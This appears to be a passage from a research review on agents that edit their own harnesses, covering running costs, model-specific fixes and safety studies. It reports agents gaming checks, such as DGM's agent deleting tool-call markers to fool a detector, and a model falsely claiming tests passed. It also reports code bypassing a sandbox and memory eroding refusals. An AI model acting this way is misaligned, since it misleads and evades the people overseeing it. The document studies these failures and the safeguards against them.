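Two harnesses can have the same pass rate and very different running costs, as the token counts of Vats and Golev suggest. Some evaluations now report both. For example, Epoch AI republishes results from Cursor's own benchmark that show the cost, tokens and steps per task next to the score. Speed also matters. Jackson and colleagues tested their new version of Composer on users and reported a 10.3% drop in latency, along with a 2.28% rise in lasting edits and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. TTHE would do badly on latency, since a user would have to wait through several rounds of edits and reruns before getting an answer.

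Model updates can make a good harness change obsolete. In late 2024, Cursor's harness showed the agent style and type errors after every code edit, returned more of a file when the agent asked for too few lines, and limited its tool calls per turn. Heule and Katz write that most of these guardrails are gone because newer models don't need them. By August 2026, a reply in the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, apparently from Cursor's staff, explained that agents now relied on a fast text search instead of the search tool that had done well in the 2025 experiment.

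Some parts of a harness exist only because of how one particular model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked poorly as its context filled up, a problem developers call context anxiety. Compaction was not enough, so the company built a harness that clears the context completely and passes written notes to a fresh agent. Heule and Katz saw similar behavior in an unnamed model and reduced it by changing the prompt. An evolved harness could contain many such fixes with no record of which model they were for.

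Someone also has to maintain what the agents add. Lopopolo's team at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that Codex had written. It then wrote down its standards and had background agents look for violations and propose fixes. Lopopolo still does not know whether a code base written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. The same uncertainty applies to an evolved harness. With each new model, its developers also have to retest the old edits or keep them without knowing whether they still help.

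## What small testbeds show about unsafe self-modification

Letting an agent edit its harness may make it less safe as well as more capable. Most of the evidence comes from small research systems, which can support three kinds of claim: that a failure can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that a safeguard prevents it. The first kind usually holds for another harness if the conditions behind the failure are also present there. Rates mostly don't carry over, and a safeguard carries over only if it works independently of the harness.

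### A perfect score without a repair

In a side experiment from May 2025, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to fix a fault in its own agent. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, but it had run none. The harness added special markers to its record of every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 for avoiding invented results and using real tools throughout.

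Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. The agent had been told not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code from it. They report that such gaming was more frequent when the agent could see that code, but they give no rates.

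One case is enough to show that a self-modifying agent can raise its score by breaking the measurement. The researchers made this possible by leaving part of the measuring system in code that the agent could edit, and a production harness with read-only logging would have blocked the edit. The finding therefore carries over to production systems when a loop can change what its grader observes. Some edits that do so will score well, and the loop will tend to keep them. Production systems can meet this condition. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to make invalid tool calls on hard tasks because its training discarded examples with invalid calls.

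### Safety losses through memory, tools and workflows

An agent can also become less safe without gaming any measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested for it separately in several parts of an agent, three of which belong to the harness.

A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored its experience in memory as written strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another test, seven models received records of past actions and their ratings. In 40 cases written for the test, the models followed the records against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average, but never acted against those interests without the records.

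One test used 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The main results don't include a comparison with agents that write a new tool for the second task, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

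The search method AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a coding workflow for Qwen2.5-72B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step could favor more detailed answers, which may be more dangerous when the request is harmful. DGM's best SWE-bench agent also made several attempts and had a model choose among them. An edit meant to improve performance can therefore weaken refusals without changing any safety feature.

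In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer prompts could explain the memory result, since models can behave worse with more text to read. After GPT-4o had built up memories from harmless tasks alone, its rate of carrying out harmful browser requests rose from 37% to 51%. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories, the rate was 38%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 22% with memories and was 17% with the extra instructions. The memories mostly describe how to complete a task, which seems to make an agent more inclined to act. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

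### How often it happens

In October 2023, Zelikman and colleagues measured how often models dropped a safety setting while editing code. They added a sandbox setting to STOP and had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each write 10,000 independent revisions of the seed improver. GPT-4's code bypassed the sandbox in 0.42% of revisions and GPT-3.5's in 0.12%. An explicit warning against changing the setting made no significant difference (0.46% and 0.17%). The models' comments gave reasons for bypassing it, such as efficiency. The group searched the code for two telltale phrases and did not run it, so the count may include harmless programs and miss other bypasses.

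Even if these rates are right, they don't give the risk of a whole run. If each edit has an independent 0.42% chance of dropping the sandbox, a run of 80 edits contains at least one such edit with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0042)⁸⁰ ≈ 29%.

Whether an unsafe edit survives depends on selection. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce STOP's limits on model calls, most early programs obeyed them, but the programs that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected those. The rate of unsafe edits among newly generated edits can therefore be far lower than the rate among the edits a loop keeps.

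In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether rates carry over. They ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, in four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), with several methods that turn past work into skills. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones. They then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. A skill for setting up a project might, for example, still contain a step that sends private settings to an outside server.

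All 21 combinations of agent and method produced unsafe skills. In 19 of them the agent retrieved such a skill during the final tasks, and in 15 the skill caused harm. These results strongly support the claim that the failure can happen in a production harness, but the rate of harm varied widely. Skills from the SkillsVote method led to harm in 18.7% of the final tasks in Claude Code but 2.7% in OpenClaw, with the same model and the same tasks. For AutoSkill, another method, the rate ranged from 14.7% in OpenClaw to 29.3% in Codex.

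Some results were consistent across agents or models. With a method called EvoSkill, harm stayed between 25% and 31% in all four agents, and in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, memory made all seven models less safe on all three benchmarks. A small testbed may therefore be a fair guide to the direction of an effect. But a developer could not have predicted that EvoSkill's rate would be stable and SkillsVote's would not. The rates also depend on what the agent learns from. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, because they tested harmless memories on harmful requests, while the final tasks used by Mao and colleagues were harmless.

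### Whether a safeguard prevents it

Claims that a safeguard works are the hardest to apply to production systems, because they cover failures that nobody has seen yet, and a different harness may allow new ones. Written instructions worked poorly even in the harnesses where researchers tested them. The warning in STOP had no measurable effect, and DGM's agent removed the markers despite its instructions. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories only as references, the share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%. Telling Qwen3-235B to check outside code for danger before adopting it worked better, raising its refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, but it still accepted nearly a third.

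Mao and colleagues tested a more elaborate safeguard, SafeEvolve. One model looks for unsafe steps in each new skill, and a second may delete or narrow those steps but not add text. The system also retires skills that later lead to harm. In OpenClaw, with two of the skill methods, SafeEvolve cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also lowered the share of harmless work completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, harm was 5.3% and the share of harmless work completed was 52.0%.

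The comparisons make this result less impressive. A version with the same controls, but guided only by usefulness, not safety, cut harm to 8.0% and completed 72.0% of the work. An existing security tool, SecureClaw, cut harm to 4.7% and completed 60.0%. The difference in harm between SafeEvolve and SecureClaw is one task out of 150. When the request itself was malicious, SafeEvolve reduced harm only from 70.4% to 66.0%. The group did not test SafeEvolve in Claude Code or Codex.

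A result of zero failures needs similar care. The main judge found that SkillOpt's skills caused no harm in the final tasks in any of the four agents, though a second judge found one harmful case in Claude Code. Each agent had only 75 such tasks, and zero failures in *n* independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 4% here.

This view is too pessimistic about safeguards that don't rely on persuading the model. If the operating system makes a file read-only, an agent without the right permissions cannot change it, whichever harness it runs in. This is the main argument for keeping safeguards outside what the agent can edit.

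### Safeguards outside the editable harness

In AHE, Lin and colleagues let the proposer write only inside the harness's own workspace. The test results, the program that records runs, the verifier and the model settings are read-only. The proposer therefore cannot raise its score by disabling the verifier, switching to a better model or increasing the reasoning budget. In the evaluations for *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Qiankai Xu added the answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished, and confirmed no cheating.

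In DGM, the agent could not see the detector, but it could edit the code that produced the markers the detector relied on. This shows that a system must protect everything an evaluator reads, as well as the evaluator itself. Zhang and colleagues also suggest including an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

Isolation does not fix a flawed measure. An early version of STOP's scorer reported accuracies above 1,000% when a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and no program had to alter the scorer for this to happen. Isolation also cannot protect everything that matters. Memory and skills have to be editable to be useful, and a developer cannot lock an agent's willingness to refuse as they would a file. A sandbox without network access can stop an agent from sending private data to a stranger, but it won't stop the agent from writing harmful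 code. Lin and colleagues describe their safeguards as incomplete.

### Production could be safer or riskier

Production harnesses already have some of these protections, such as the sandbox in Codex and the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code. Claude Code's automatic memory consists of notes, so it cannot rewrite the permission system the way a research agent can rewrite its own code. Changes to the program itself normally go through engineers and tests.

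A benchmark container holds nothing valuable and disappears after the task, while a deployed agent may have real passwords and access to a company's systems. The deployed agent also has more places where a bad instruction can persist, such as skills, notes, hooks and connected tools. In long sessions, compaction may delete a restriction the user set, as it deleted customers' requests in Xu's experiment.

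Longer use can also reveal failures that a short test would miss. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's behavior on ten test questions stayed stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

None of these studies measured harm in live use or ran the same evolved change with permission controls on and off. The tests in Claude Code and Codex ran a model from another company in disposable containers, and half of the tasks the agent learned from were malicious. It is therefore unclear whether the protections in production outweigh the added risks.

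### Auditing the harness when the model is frozen

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that checking only the model is not enough for a self-improving agent if changes to its harness can alter what it does. They write that AI companies' safety frameworks already test models with good harnesses, but mostly schedule new assessments around training, such as after a training run ends. An agent could rewrite its harness between assessments without triggering a new one.

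Their argument starts from a simple bound. Suppose that an agent repeatedly revises its work, that the quality starts at *V*₀ and can never exceed *B*, and that round *t* adds a gain of *η*ₜ. Then

Σ *η*ₜ ≤ *B* − *V*₀,

so the gains must shrink toward zero. They can avoid shrinking only if the set of changes within the agent's reach keeps growing. The argument then needs two assumptions, which the paper states openly and does not prove. One is that rewriting the harness can enlarge this set while the model stays frozen. An agent might, for example, write a script for isolating tests, which lets it check patches that it could not check before. The other is that each frozen model has some final ceiling that no harness can raise. If both hold, a frozen model guarantees that progress stops eventually, but not that the agent's abilities stay steady until then.

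The paper's data don't test the first assumption. When mini-SWE-agent revised its work on 55 SWE-bench Lite tasks, the average gain per round with Claude Sonnet fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, changes also tended to get smaller over a session, but sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern. Neither comparison varies the harness.

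The HotpotQA experiments by Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that changing the harness can let a model complete at least some tasks it otherwise fails. With an evolved harness, the same model reliably answered a question that it never answered with the starting harness, though the change helped in this way on few of the hard questions.

The main practical objection to a full audit of every harness change is cost. Production harnesses change constantly, and the gains from evolving a mature harness are usually small, so these audits would mostly produce false alarms. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their criterion errs toward false alarms. But an agent can become less safe without becoming more capable. The coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of the harmful requests had the same weights throughout. This kind of safety loss is a better reason to audit harness changes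 than the risk of runaway improvement, for which there is much less evidence. A developer could run a short set of refusal and permission tests on every change and save the full audit for changes that add tools, memory or access.

The paper also proposes an experiment to test its hypothesis, but its authors did not run it. They would keep the model fixed and compare four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them for later rounds. Each would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after a success. They would record the gain per round and the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. If that share stayed the same across all four, these harness changes would not extend what the model can do, and an audit of the model alone would miss none of its capabilities. The design does not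 measure safety, so it would need a set of harmful requests at each step to show whether refusals also change with the harness.
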